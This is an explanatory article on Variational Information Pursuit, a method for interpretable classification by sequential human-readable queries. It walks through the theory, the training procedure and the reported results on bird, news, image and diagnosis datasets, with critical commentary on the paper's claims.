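# Variational Information Pursuit: the ICLR 2023 paper by Chattopadhyay, Chan, Haeffele, Geman and Vidal

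## Predicting by asking questions, and why the first version was slow

Variational Information Pursuit (V-IP) is a machine-learning method for classification, the task of giving an input such as a photograph one label from a fixed list. A V-IP classifier asks a short series of questions that a person can understand about the input and predicts the label from the answers alone, so the questions and answers serve as the explanation of the prediction. Chattopadhyay, Chan, Haeffele, Geman and Vidal introduced the method in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, a poster paper at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Four of the five had published an earlier version at Johns Hopkins University in 2022, which chose its questions with a slow statistical model. V-IP uses two neural networks instead.

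*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the earlier version, works through a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The photograph comes from CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes/no attributes, such as the colour of the belly or the shape of the bill. The first few questions cut the 200 species to a small group. A question about the length of the bill then ruled out the nighthawk, and one about size ruled out smaller birds such as the mangrove cuckoo and the brown creeper. That left several similar-looking, medium-sized brown water birds. Two questions about colour pointed to the black-footed albatross, and the answers to the next few agreed. A separate neural network, which the team had trained to recognise the attributes, answered each question from the photograph. Anyone who doubts the label can check the answers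 against the photograph.

### The authors' case against explaining afterwards

Most work on explaining neural networks takes a finished model and explains its predictions afterwards. These post hoc explanations are often attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced the output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that there is little guarantee such explanations describe how the model works, and they cite earlier research in support. Adebayo and colleagues found that several popular attribution methods behave much like edge detectors and barely respond to the parameters of the model they are meant to explain. Yang and Kim found that the methods often mark irrelevant features as important, and Slack and colleagues showed that someone can manipulate post hoc explanations to hide a model's bias.

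The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that it computes its prediction from the explanation. The 2022 paper sets four requirements for an explanation. It should suit the task and the user. For example, parts of an image may satisfy someone sorting photographs, while a doctor may want to hear that a pulmonary embolism is unlikely because the patient's D-dimer level is low. The explanation should also be composed of elementary units, use as few of them as possible, and be sufficient, meaning that nothing outside it affects the prediction.

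The team tested sufficiency on MNIST images of handwritten digits. For each image, they compared how well the digit could be predicted from the small patches their method had looked at and from the same number of top-ranked patches in an attribution map. Their patches gave 96.78% accuracy, against 87.98% for DeepSHAP, the best of the attribution methods. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, DeepSHAP did better, with 88.36% to their 85.60%. The digit result is weaker evidence for their method than the gap suggests, because they scored every set of patches with the same kind of generative model that had picked their own. Attribution maps are also designed to rank how much each part of an image influences a different network, not to produce a short sufficient set, as the team acknowledges.

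One existing design, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts human-specified concepts and then computes the label from them, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the second step is usually itself a black box. A decision tree, which predicts through a sequence of readable questions, is the closest in spirit to their method. But each split divides the training data, so deep branches are fitted to only a few examples and overfit. *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, a 2025 conference tutorial by Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal, still argues for interpretable models. It contrasts a black box that reports Alzheimer's disease "with 98.6% probability" from a brain scan with a model that also points to atrophy in a particular region.

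### Queries, histories and bits

A *query* is a question about an input, and the question's meaning is clear to the user. The user chooses the *query set* Q, which is the fixed list of queries that the method may ask. For the birds, Q contains the 312 attributes. For digits, it can contain every 3×3 patch of the image, and the answer to each query is the pixel values in that patch. For news headlines, the 2022 team used 1,000 queries of the form "does this word occur?". The *history* is the list of queries asked so far about one input, with their answers.

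Write X for the input, Y for its label and q(X) for the answer to query q. The method assumes that the answers to all of Q carry everything the input reveals about the label:

$$p(y \mid x) = p\big(y \mid \{x' : q(x') = q(x)\ \text{for all } q \in Q\}\big)$$

Two photographs with the same 312 answers must have the same probability for each species. If the answers leave out information that matters for identifying the species, no ordering of the queries will recover it.

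A good query is one whose answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the label. *Mutual information*, written I(q(X); Y), measures the expected reduction in bits. Suppose eight species are equally likely and the answer to each query depends only on the species. A query that is true of four species provides exactly one bit, because either answer leaves four candidates. A query that is true of only one species provides about 0.54 bits, because "yes" identifies the species, but seven times out of eight the answer is "no" and rules out only one candidate. These values fall if the answer varies within a species or the network supplying it makes mistakes.

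*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, r:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{r(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the label probabilities after an answer and those before it. In the eight-species case, the divergence is one bit for either answer to the halving query. For the one-species query, it is three bits after a "yes" and about 0.19 after a "no". Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average to the same 0.54 bits.

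Identifying one of 200 equally likely bird species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so even questions that each halved the remaining species would need nearly eight steps on average. Bird attributes rarely split the remaining species evenly, so the 2022 version's average of 14.7 queries per photograph is not long by that standard.

### The Information Pursuit rule

Ideally the method would use the strategy with the shortest average explanation among all those that keep the KL divergence between p(Y | X) and p(Y | explanation) below a small tolerance. Finding that strategy is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for query sets of any size. The authors settle for a greedy rule, Information Pursuit (IP), which takes the best next query without planning further ahead. It gives each query a score G, the information that the answer is expected to add about the label:

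$$G_0(q) = I(q(X); Y), \qquad G_k(q) = I(q(X); Y \mid S_k)$$

IP begins with the query that has the largest G_0, and after k answers it chooses the one with the largest G_k. Here S_k, the history after k queries, is the event that an input gives the k answers observed so far. The first query is the same for every input. Later queries depend on the input only through its earlier answers, so two inputs with the same history get the same next query. In the 2022 experiments, an image of a 0 and an image of a 5 both had a black patch at the centre, so IP next chose the same patch in the lower left of each. Both of these patches had a white corner. The third patch was black in the image of the 5, and from then on the probabilities shifted away from the digit 0.

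IP stops when no remaining query would add more than a negligible amount of information. A simpler version stops when one label's probability passes a threshold such as 99%. IP then predicts the most probable label given the queries and answers so far.

The rule is much older than the deep networks now used with it. Geman and Jedynak (1996), in *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*, developed it as "active testing", modelling it on the parlour game Twenty Questions. Their hypotheses were possible positions of a road, and their queries were filters that respond to short road segments. At each step the program worked out which filter, and where, would remove the most uncertainty given the earlier results, applied it, and repeated the calculation. Given a starting point and a direction, it followed highways in southern France for around a hundred kilometres without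 manual help.

### How G-IP carries out the rule

IP requires the joint probability of every possible answer and label, given the history. Counting cases in the training data works only for the first few queries, because soon few or no training images match the current history. Fourteen yes/no answers, for example, allow 16,384 different histories.

Earlier implementations avoided this by assuming that, once the label is known, the answers are independent of one another. Branson and colleagues did so when they asked a human user questions chosen by IP about the same bird photographs. The assumption makes the arithmetic easy, since each answer multiplies the probability of each label by one number, but it is usually false. Suppose the young of some species are brown all over and the adults are white. Knowing the species does not make "is the back brown?" independent of "are the wings brown?",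 because age determines both answers. A model that treats them as independent counts the same evidence twice, so its probabilities become too extreme, and it still scores the second question as informative after the first has settled it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues judged the assumption inadequate for most practical tasks and dropped it.

They replaced it with the weaker assumption that the answers are independent given both the label and a vector of hidden variables Z, which represents shared causes such as lighting, camera position or texture. The project page for *Information Pursuit* calls this version Generative Information Pursuit, or G-IP.

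1. Before any prediction, the team trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on answers and labels. A VAE is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses each example into values of Z, and a decoder that turns Z and a label back into a probability for every answer to every query. For the birds, the training answers came from the attribute-recognising network and not from human annotations, so that the VAE could allow for that network's errors.
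2. For the first query, G-IP draws many values of Z at random, averages the decoder's outputs over them, computes the mutual information of each query and asks the best one.
3. When the answer arrives, G-IP updates the label probabilities by Bayes' theorem: it multiplies each label's old probability by the probability of that answer under the label, and rescales.
4. It then draws new values of Z that fit the history. No formula gives these directly, so G-IP uses the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (sampling by a guided random walk).
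5. Averaging the decoder over these samples gives the joint probability of answer and label for each query, and from it the mutual information. G-IP asks the query with the most, and returns to step 3 until the stopping rule applies.

Each move of the random walk in step 4 has the form

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, g + \sqrt{2\eta}\, \varepsilon$$

where g is the gradient, with respect to z, of the log-probability of the hidden values together with the history under a given label, η is a step size and ε is random noise. The gradient pulls z towards values that would explain the answers so far, and the noise keeps the walk from settling on one of them.

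A photograph of a great crested flycatcher illustrates the loop. The first five queries established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upperparts, which left four likely species. The sixth query, about the breast, made the green jay and Scott's oriole less likely. The seventh, about the colour of the back, separated the flycatcher from the tropical kingbird. After nine queries, the flycatcher's probability had reached 99%.

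### Where the time goes

The authors give the computational complexity of one G-IP step as O(N + |Q|m), where N is the number of Langevin moves, |Q| the number of queries, and m the number of combinations of an answer and a label. In the 2022 experiments, N was 12,000 for images and birds and 10,000 for headlines. Each move starts from the result of the previous one and needs a new gradient through the decoder, so even a faster graphics processor cannot run the moves of one walk in parallel.

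The second term grows with the number of possible answers to each question. With 312 yes/no attributes and 200 species, each step needs about 125,000 probabilities. A digit image has 676 patches of 3×3 black and white pixels, and each patch has 512 possible answers, so with ten labels each step needs almost 3.5 million probabilities.

G-IP must repeat all of this after each answer, because a new answer changes which hidden values are plausible, and again for each new input. Headlines took the most steps. Because most words are absent from most headlines, G-IP needed about 199 queries on average to settle on a topic, or about two million Langevin moves per headline. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* describes learning and inference with a full generative model as "often intractable for complex tasks".

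The 2022 paper suggests speeding up G-IP by sampling faster and by arranging the queries in a hierarchy to avoid scoring all of them. The method would still need a good generative model of all the answers, which is hard to learn on complex data. G-IP only has to identify the best next query, but it does so by estimating the joint distribution of every answer and label.

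## How two networks learn to choose questions without a generative model

V-IP trains two neural networks together instead of modeling the joint distribution of answers and labels. The *querier* takes a history and picks the next query, and the *classifier* takes a history and gives a probability for each label. The classifier's loss can also train the querier, because queries whose answers lead to better predictions lower the loss.

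### The objective

Start with an input X and a history S of randomly chosen queries. The querier g adds one query, and the classifier f predicts the label from the longer history. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* trains both networks on

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{X,S}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid X)\,\big\|\,f(S \cup \{(q, q(X))\})\big)\Big], \qquad q = g(S)$$

The prediction after one more answer should therefore be as close as possible, on average over inputs and histories, to the label probabilities given the whole input. V-IP is called "variational" because it finds the most informative query by solving an optimisation problem, without calculating the information itself.

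The true distribution p(Y | X) is unknown, because a training photograph comes with one label and no probabilities. Fortunately, V-IP doesn't need it. For any input, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid X)\,\|\,f\big) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \mid X}\big[-\log_2 f(Y)\big] - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here f(Y) is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. H(Y | X) is the entropy of the label given the input, which is the uncertainty in bits that remains after reading all of X. Neither network can change H(Y | X), so minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising the other term, the cross-entropy. This is the usual training loss of a classifier, and computing it requires only labelled inputs.

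### Why the best querier follows Information Pursuit

Take one fixed history s and suppose that the querier picks q. Averaged over all inputs that share this history, the cross-entropy after the answer is

$$L_s(q, f) = H(Y \mid s) - I(q(X); Y \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid s, q(X))\,\|\,f(s, q(X))\big)\Big]$$

H(Y | s) is the uncertainty about the label before the query, and it is the same whichever query comes next. The KL divergence at the end is the classifier's excess error, meaning how far its prediction is from the true label probabilities given the longer history. Starting from the KL objective instead of the cross-entropy replaces H(Y | s) with I(X; Y | s) and leaves the rest of the formula the same.

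The excess error is never negative, and it is zero when the classifier outputs the true probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the answers in the history, not on how the queries were chosen, so the same classifier is best for every querier. With that classifier, the loss is H(Y | s) − I(q(X); Y | s). The query with the most mutual information minimizes this loss, and it is the query IP selects. A flexible enough querier can choose separately for each history, so the best one selects the same query as IP for every history.

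*Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Covert, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this argument for a nearly identical method. The V-IP paper states the result as Proposition 1. An intermediate equality in its appendix proof fails when the two queries being compared differ, but the result still holds because the direct argument does not use that equality.

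The argument requires the querier to choose questions from the history alone. If it could see the whole photograph, it might ask about the length of the bill only when the bird was an albatross. The classifier could then identify albatrosses from the question itself, whatever the answer was. Covert and colleagues state that their result does not cover methods that select features after looking at all of them.

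Training must also give every possible history some chance of appearing, and the networks must be flexible enough to represent the best solution. The result also assumes a single best query. Covert and colleagues show that if several tie, a querier that chooses at random may divide its choices among them. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023), Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the match with IP as proved for networks of infinite capacity, and add that finite networks can follow a slightly different strategy.

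### When an imperfect classifier misleads the querier

An example with four equally likely labels shows how the two strategies can differ. The initial uncertainty is two bits. Query A splits the labels two and two, so either answer leaves one bit. Query B tests for a single label. A "yes", with probability 1/4, leaves no uncertainty, and a "no" leaves three labels, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. On average, B leaves 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, so it provides 0.811 bits of information, compared with one bit from A.

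Now suppose the classifier is exact after B but has an excess error of 0.3 bits after A. A moderate mistake is enough to cause this, such as giving 79% to one of the two remaining labels and 21% to the other when they are equally likely.

| Next query | Information gained (bits) | Loss with an exact classifier | Loss with a classifier 0.3 bits off after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: splits the labels 2/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
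| B: isolates one label | 0.811 | 1.189 | 1.189 |

The querier learns to ask A, as IP would, when trained with the exact classifier, but B when trained with the flawed one. Any excess error above 0.189 bits after A would reverse the choice. So the guarantee applies to the optimum of the objective, which a trained network may not reach.

Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, analyse the same kind of error in a method that estimates mutual information from the drop in a classifier's loss when one more answer arrives. Error before the answer raises the estimate and error after it lowers the estimate, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Queries compared from the same history share the error before the answer, so only differences in the error after it can change their ranking, as in the example.

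They still expect an imperfect model to perform well, because it repeats the choices that lowered the loss in training. That is reasonable as far as accuracy goes, since in the example B is the better question for a classifier that handles A badly. But a user who reads the sequence of questions as a ranking by information would be misled, because B came first due to a weakness in the classifier.

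### Inputs, scores and gradients

Histories vary in length, but ordinary networks take inputs of a fixed size, so V-IP uses masking. The input has a slot for every query in Q, which holds the answer if the query is in the history and zero otherwise. For digits, the input is an image with the unseen patches blanked out. A zero is ambiguous if it can also be a real answer, such as a black pixel, so Covert and colleagues suggest also giving the network the mask. Masking discards the order of the queries, but the label probabilities depend only on which answers are in the history.

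The querier outputs one score for each query in Q, and V-IP selects the query with the highest score. This takes a single pass through a network, whereas G-IP needed thousands of Langevin moves to choose a query. The querier is trained only to give the best query the highest score, so the scores don't measure information in bits.

Picking the top score creates a difficulty for gradient descent, which relies on knowing how the loss would change if the scores changed slightly. A slight change usually leaves the same query on top, so the loss does not move and the gradient is zero. V-IP gets around this with a straight-through softmax. A softmax turns the scores a₁, a₂, … into positive weights that add up to one:

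$$w_i = \frac{\exp(a_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j / \tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how evenly the softmax spreads the weight. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1.0, while at 0.2 the top query gets over 99%. V-IP makes its prediction using a hard choice, which adds only the top query's answer to the history, but it computes the gradient as if it had used the soft weights. Training can then raise the score of a query that would have helped more, although the mismatch makes the gradient approximate. V-IP lowers the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 during training, which brings the soft weights closer to the hard choice.

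One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a labelled input, together with its answers to all the queries in Q.
2. Build a history by selecting some of those queries and revealing their answers.
3. Give the masked history to the querier, which picks one more query.
4. Add that query's answer and give the longer history to the classifier.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the prediction and the true label, and use its gradient to update both networks.

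A trained V-IP model may ask only a few queries about each input, but step 1 requires the answer to every query for each training input, because any query may appear in a random history. *IP-CRR* (2025), which applies the V-IP objective to chest radiology reports, has a large language model answer every query for every report before training the two networks.

### Which histories to train on

Step 2 does not specify how to build the history. V-IP begins with random histories and later switches to ones that the current querier produces. For the later stage, Kolek and colleagues draw a random length, start from an empty history and let the querier choose queries until the history reaches that length.

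Training starts with random histories because an untrained querier picks poor queries, which Kolek and colleagues report hurts training. Covert and colleagues add that an untrained classifier gives the querier no signal about which answers are useful. The four-label example suggests that random histories also help by continuing to make the classifier predict from the answer to A alone. If the querier built every history from the start and came to prefer B, the classifier would rarely see that case and would have little chance to correct the error that made A look bad.

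How the random histories are drawn also matters. Gadgil and colleagues first choose the size of the history, with every size equally likely, and then choose its members. If they instead included each query with probability one half, nearly all histories drawn from the 312 bird attributes would contain between 130 and 180 answers. The networks would then almost never train on short histories, which matter most for a method meant to ask few questions.

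Random histories alone are not enough in practice, because the bird attributes have 2³¹² subsets and a querier that follows IP will encounter only a tiny fraction of them. V-IP's ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, compared random histories, histories built by the querier, and a combination of the two. They also compared masking with networks that take the history as an unordered set of query-answer pairs. The published method uses masking and both kinds of history.

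Covert and colleagues tested how the choice of training histories affects accuracy in their own version of the method, using MNIST digits and treating each pixel as a query. When they trained on histories that the model had chosen, accuracy was 69.5% after five pixels and 95.0% after twenty, compared with 57.8% and 81.9% when they trained on random histories. After fifty pixels, the gap was still about nine percentage points.

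In theory the gap should not exist. Covert and colleagues explain that each history is a separate problem, and that the choice of training histories only changes how much weight each problem gets. Perfect networks would solve all of them under either scheme. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, so it helps to concentrate both on the histories that will occur in use. The gap is good evidence that a trained network can fall far enough short of the optimum to matter.

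Both schemes train the querier only on the prediction that immediately follows each query. No gradient passes from a later prediction back to an earlier choice, so the querier isn't trained to ask questions that help only in combination with others. The trained querier is therefore greedy, like IP.

### When to stop asking

V-IP can ask the same fixed number of queries about every input, or it can vary the number so that easy inputs get shorter explanations than hard ones. The paper gives two criteria for variable-length stopping. Under the MAP (maximum a posteriori) criterion, V-IP stops as IP does, when the probability of a label reaches a threshold such as 99%. Under the stability criterion, it stops when further answers no longer change the prediction much.

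The two criteria behave differently on ambiguous inputs. If a photograph is so blurred that two species remain equally likely even with all 312 answers, no label will reach 99%, and under the MAP criterion, querying would continue until the queries ran out. The stability criterion would end it once the probabilities had settled at half each. But with a loose tolerance, the stability criterion could end querying too early, because an answer may change the probabilities little even if its query was informative on average. In the earlier example with eight species, a "no" to the one-species query moved the probabilities by only about 0.19 bits.

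IP's original rule is to stop when no remaining query would add much information. V-IP cannot directly apply this rule because its querier identifies the best query without estimating how informative it is. Gadgil and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of both V-IP and Covert and colleagues' method. They replace the querier with a network that predicts how much the answer to each remaining query will reduce the classifier's loss. If the classifier is exact, the average reduction equals the mutual information. Their model can divide each estimate by the cost of obtaining the answer and stop when the highest ratio is too low.

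Chattopadhyay and colleagues also prove that requiring a set level of confidence for every prediction never takes fewer questions than requiring that level only on average, provided that one uses the best strategy in each case. For example, some patients' conditions will stay uncertain after any number of tests, so it makes sense to stop testing them early.

### A near-identical method from the same winter

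Covert and colleagues, at the University of Washington, posted their paper in January 2023, a month before the V-IP paper appeared, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. A footnote in their paper describes V-IP as a similar approach proposed concurrently. They cared more about limiting how much information had to be collected than about explaining predictions. Staff in an emergency department don't have time to take every measurement, so they wanted a model that would choose which to take next for each patient. Their method, greedy dynamic feature selection (GDFS), has a policy network in place of V-IP's querier and a predictor in place of its classifier.

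GDFS and V-IP have the same optimum, in which the classifier outputs the true label probabilities and the querier picks the query with the most mutual information. Covert and colleagues also extend the result to predicting a number instead of a label. With squared error loss, the best policy picks the measurement expected to leave the least variance in the number.

The methods differ in how they pass gradients through the choice of query. GDFS adds noise to the scores and applies a softmax, which gives a sample from the Concrete distribution. During training, its predictor therefore receives most of one measurement mixed with small fractions of others, while V-IP's classifier receives one complete answer. The mixture approaches a single measurement as the softmax temperature falls. Covert and colleagues train at a series of temperatures and keep the version that does best on held-out data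 when it selects a single measurement, as it will in use.

The methods also differ in their order of training. GDFS first trains the predictor alone on random subsets of measurements, then trains both networks together on subsets that the policy chooses. V-IP trains both networks from the beginning and changes only the source of the histories. Gadgil and colleagues considered the methods similar enough to treat as a single baseline and ran only the Concrete version. Their comparisons therefore test the shared objective but not V-IP's straight-through gradient.

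Both methods also tie the trained network to a fixed list of queries, because each output slot stands for one of them. When Kolek and colleagues tried to learn the queries as well, every change to the list altered what the slots meant, and the querier's choices became close to random. They had to alternate between updating the queries and retraining the networks. *Dynamic Feature Selection from Variable Feature Sets Using Features of Features* (2025) extends the one-step-ahead loss of GDFS to cases where the available measurements vary from one input to the next.

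## Measured speed and accuracy

The experiments in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* cover bird species, news topics, small images and medical diagnosis.

| Data | What the method identifies | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | one of 200 bird species | 312 yes/no attributes |
| HuffingtonNews | the topic of a news headline | whether each of 1,000 words occurs |
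| MNIST, KMNIST, Fashion-MNIST | a digit, a cursive Japanese character or an item of clothing | small square patches of the image |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | the object in a small colour photograph | patches of 8×8 pixels |
| SymCAT-200, SymCAT-300, SymCAT-400 | the disease of a simulated patient | symptoms |
| MuZhi, Dxy | the disease of a real patient | symptoms |

One baseline makes queries in random order, which shows how much choosing them well helps. G-IP is the natural comparison because it follows the same rule, but more slowly. The other baselines come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. RAM, the recurrent attention model, is a network that looks at one small part of an image at a time and learns where to look next from whether its final prediction was right. RAM+ is a later variant. REFUEL takes a similar approach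 to diagnosis and adds a reward for uncovering symptoms that the patient has.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues took the results for the diagnosis systems REFUEL and BSODA, and for the CIFAR baselines, from other papers. Differences in network size or training could account for part of any gap in those comparisons.

### Speed

According to the abstract, V-IP is 10 to 100 times faster than IP. The text gives times only for MNIST, where G-IP took 47 seconds per query and V-IP took 0.11 seconds. That makes V-IP about 400 times faster, well above the range in the abstract. Without times for the other datasets, readers can't tell where that range came from.

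G-IP presumably spends nearly all of the 47 seconds on the random walk through the hidden variables. If it made 12,000 moves per query, as it did on images in 2022, each move took about four milliseconds, including its share of the scoring. To match V-IP's speed, it would have to make fewer than 30 moves per query, far too few to find hidden values consistent with the history.

For a single image, five patches would take G-IP almost four minutes and V-IP about half a second. At five patches per image, G-IP would take 27 days to process the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set one at a time. The team ran G-IP only once because, they said, a run on MNIST takes weeks.

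These times cover inference, the use of a trained model on a new input, and exclude training, which both methods need. The speed-up applies only to the comparison with G-IP. A trained reinforcement-learning policy is as fast as V-IP because both pick the next query with one pass through a network. Any advantage V-IP has over those methods must therefore be in accuracy or the number of questions.

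### Accuracy for a given number of questions

A method that asks every question will usually predict well, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well it chooses questions. The team instead plotted test accuracy against explanation length, the number of queries asked, and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect score is 1. This score is roughly the average accuracy across those lengths. Suppose one method is right 50%, 80%, 90% and 90% of the time after one, two, three and four queries, and another is right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Both end at 90%, but the first averages 77.5% and the second 60%.

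G-IP scored 0.736 on the bird dataset and V-IP scored 0.716. G-IP also scored higher on HuffingtonNews and MNIST. V-IP scored higher on KMNIST (0.911 to 0.872) and Fashion-MNIST.

Both methods approximate the same rule, so the differences must come from how well each one approximates it and how well it predicts from the answers it gets. G-IP depends on a model of how the answers vary together. Cursive characters and clothes vary more than digits, so this model plausibly fits them less well, while V-IP doesn't need to model that variation. Five datasets are too few to establish this explanation, but the pattern is the one expected from the argument for V-IP.

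The small gaps deserve little weight. G-IP was run only once, so how much its score would vary with retraining is unknown. V-IP's own score on HuffingtonNews is 0.680 in the main results and 0.664 in an appendix, a difference of 0.016, which is nearly as large as G-IP's lead of 0.020 on the bird dataset. The abstract's description of V-IP's performance as "competitive" with IP is fair.

The score also measures accuracy, not agreement with IP, and the four-label example showed that the two can come apart.

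"Variational Information Pursuit" reports that reinforcement learning does worse than G-IP, and its abstract states that V-IP finds much shorter chains of queries than reinforcement learning does. In principle, a reinforcement learner has an advantage because it can learn to ask questions that help only several steps later. But it has to find such strategies by trial and error, often with a single reward for the whole series of choices, while V-IP gets a training signal after each query. V-IP's better result is therefore stronger evidence that its objective is easier to train than that planning ahead isn't worthwhile.

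### Diagnosis

The paper's largest claim is about diagnosis, where the abstract calls V-IP's performance "far superior to the generative modelling approach". That approach is BSODA, which, like G-IP, uses a generative model to choose which symptom to ask about next.

On the SymCAT data with 200 possible diseases, V-IP diagnosed 68.1% of patients correctly, compared with 55.6% for BSODA. It was also clearly more accurate with 300 and 400 diseases. But these patients are simulated from a table of how often each disease produces each symptom, so the supply of training examples is unlimited. That suits a method that has to learn good questions to ask for a huge number of possible histories.

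MuZhi and Dxy come from conversations between patients and doctors on Chinese medical websites, and BSODA slightly outperformed V-IP on both. On MuZhi, the reinforcement learner REFUEL also beat V-IP, 71.8% to 70.6%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute V-IP's weaker results to the small size of these datasets. That is believable because MuZhi has only 710 patients and Dxy 527, and deep networks easily overfit so few examples. A generative model builds in assumptions about how symptoms arise, which can help when data is scarce. The explanation would be firmer if the team had also trained V-IP on a few hundred SymCAT patients and seen its lead disappear.

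The gap of 1.2 percentage points on MuZhi is too small to show that V-IP is less accurate. The usual test set has 142 patients, so the gap amounts to fewer than two people. For a test set of that size, the standard error of an accuracy near 71% is almost four percentage points.

The real data does rule out the broad version of the claims. V-IP is "far superior" only on the simulated patients. The paper's introduction says that V-IP beats reinforcement learning "in all experiments", while its discussion of related work says "in almost all cases". REFUEL's result on MuZhi contradicts the introduction but is consistent with the later wording. For a hospital deciding whether to use such a system, the two small datasets matter more than the three large ones, and they give no reason to prefer V-IP on accuracy.

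### The price of being interpretable

None of these baselines shows how much accuracy V-IP loses by using only human-readable queries. After a conference reviewer asked about this, the team added a comparison with black boxes, meaning ordinary networks that offer no explanation. The comparison covers V-IP when it stops querying, V-IP with the answers to every query, a black box given those same answers, and a black box given the raw input.

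Each step in that series isolates a different source of lost accuracy. The gap between V-IP when it stops and V-IP with all the answers is the accuracy lost by keeping the explanation short. If a black box does better with the same complete set of answers, V-IP is losing accuracy because its single classifier must handle any history, long or short. Any further gain a black box gets from the raw input comes from information that the query set does not capture.

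On HuffingtonNews, V-IP used 196 queries on average, close to the 199 G-IP used in 2022, and identified the correct topic 67.2% of the time. A black-box model given the raw text reached 86.5%. It had access to word order and to words outside the query list, both of which the queries omit.

The explanation is also hard to call short. Most of the 196 answers indicate only that a word is absent, and a user could check the prediction faster by reading the headline. V-IP is still interpretable by design here, but this gives the user little benefit.

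On CIFAR-10, the average is only 9.8 patches per photograph, but each patch covers a large part of the picture. The photographs are 32×32 pixels, so one 8×8 patch is a sixteenth of the picture, and 9.8 patches could cover up to about 61% of it, or less if they overlap. A 3×3 patch on MNIST covers just over 1% of the image.

A patch also contains far more information than a yes/no answer. Each patch has 64 coloured pixels, or 192 numbers, while a bird attribute is at most one bit. Explanation length is the number of queries, so ten patches and ten attributes count as equally long even though they take very different amounts of effort to read. The measure is still a sensible way to compare methods that use the same query set, as the paper does with V-IP and G-IP.

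## What the method depends on: good questions, correct answers and one-step choices

### What a pixel patch explains

A patch also lacks a fixed meaning. "Is the belly yellow?" means the same thing for every bird, but a query about one square of a photograph may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* gives the example of V-IP classifying a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog. The first patch, near the centre, shows the snout, and most of the probability moves to "cat", according to the paper because the snout looks like the left side of a cat's face. Later patches favour "dog", whose probability passes 99% once a patch shows the left ear.

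The paper uses the words "snout" and "ear" to describe what the patches contain, but the classifier receives only pixels. For CIFAR-10, it has the same architecture as the black box in the paper's accuracy comparison. It could have responded to the shape of the ear, the colour of the fur or something in the background. The user learns which parts of the photograph the classifier used and can be sure that nothing else affected the prediction. This is a stronger guarantee than an attribution map provides, but it doesn't explain why those parts suggested a dog.

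Patches of a digit are easier to interpret, because nine black or white pixels usually show part of a stroke, its edge or the background. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried several patch sizes and chose 3×3 as a compromise between how clear each query is and how many are needed. Reducing images to black and white does more harm with clothing, because shirts and coats are hard to tell apart without shades of grey.

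### Letting a language model write the questions

Questions in words avoid this problem, but someone has to write them, and together they have to be sufficient. Even the 312 bird attributes are not sufficient. A network given all the answers identifies 76.3% of the birds, compared with 82.7% for one given the photographs. Wrong answers may account for part of that gap, and missing questions for the rest. The V-IP paper describes the difficulty of finding a good query set as a limitation of the framework.

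*Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to write the questions. GPT-3 listed useful visual attributes and their values for each species, and each entry, such as "Size: Medium", became a query, "medium size". The combined list had 518 queries. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, answered them by scoring how well each phrase matched a picture.

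When CLIP answered the questions in both lists, GPT-3's list and the 312 human-written attributes gave similar accuracy for the first 16 queries. After 96 queries, GPT-3's list was about seven percentage points ahead. The abstract presents this as beating V-IP with "human annotated concepts", but people had written only the questions. The result favours GPT-3's questions but is little evidence about the automatic system as a whole. In a comparison with another interpretable method, the automatic system identified 63.6% of the birds. The original V-IP, whose answers came from a network trained on human annotations, reached 75.2%.

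Chan and colleagues warn that GPT-3 can also generate concepts that are not visual. The GPT-generated bird queries in *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal, 2024) include "fast, erratic flight patterns", which a single photograph cannot show.

Other methods prune such lists with hand-written rules that remove near-duplicates and queries that name a class. Chan and colleagues argue that V-IP needs no pruning because it never picks an uninformative query. This works for duplicates, since "is it small?" adds little once "is it tiny?" has been answered. They apply the same reasoning to class names, because "is it a blue jay?" provides only about 0.045 bits among 200 equally likely species. But when only a blue jay and one other equally likely species remain, the question provides a full bit, the most any yes/no question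 can. V-IP's explanation could then end with a query that names the class, so removing class names still matters.

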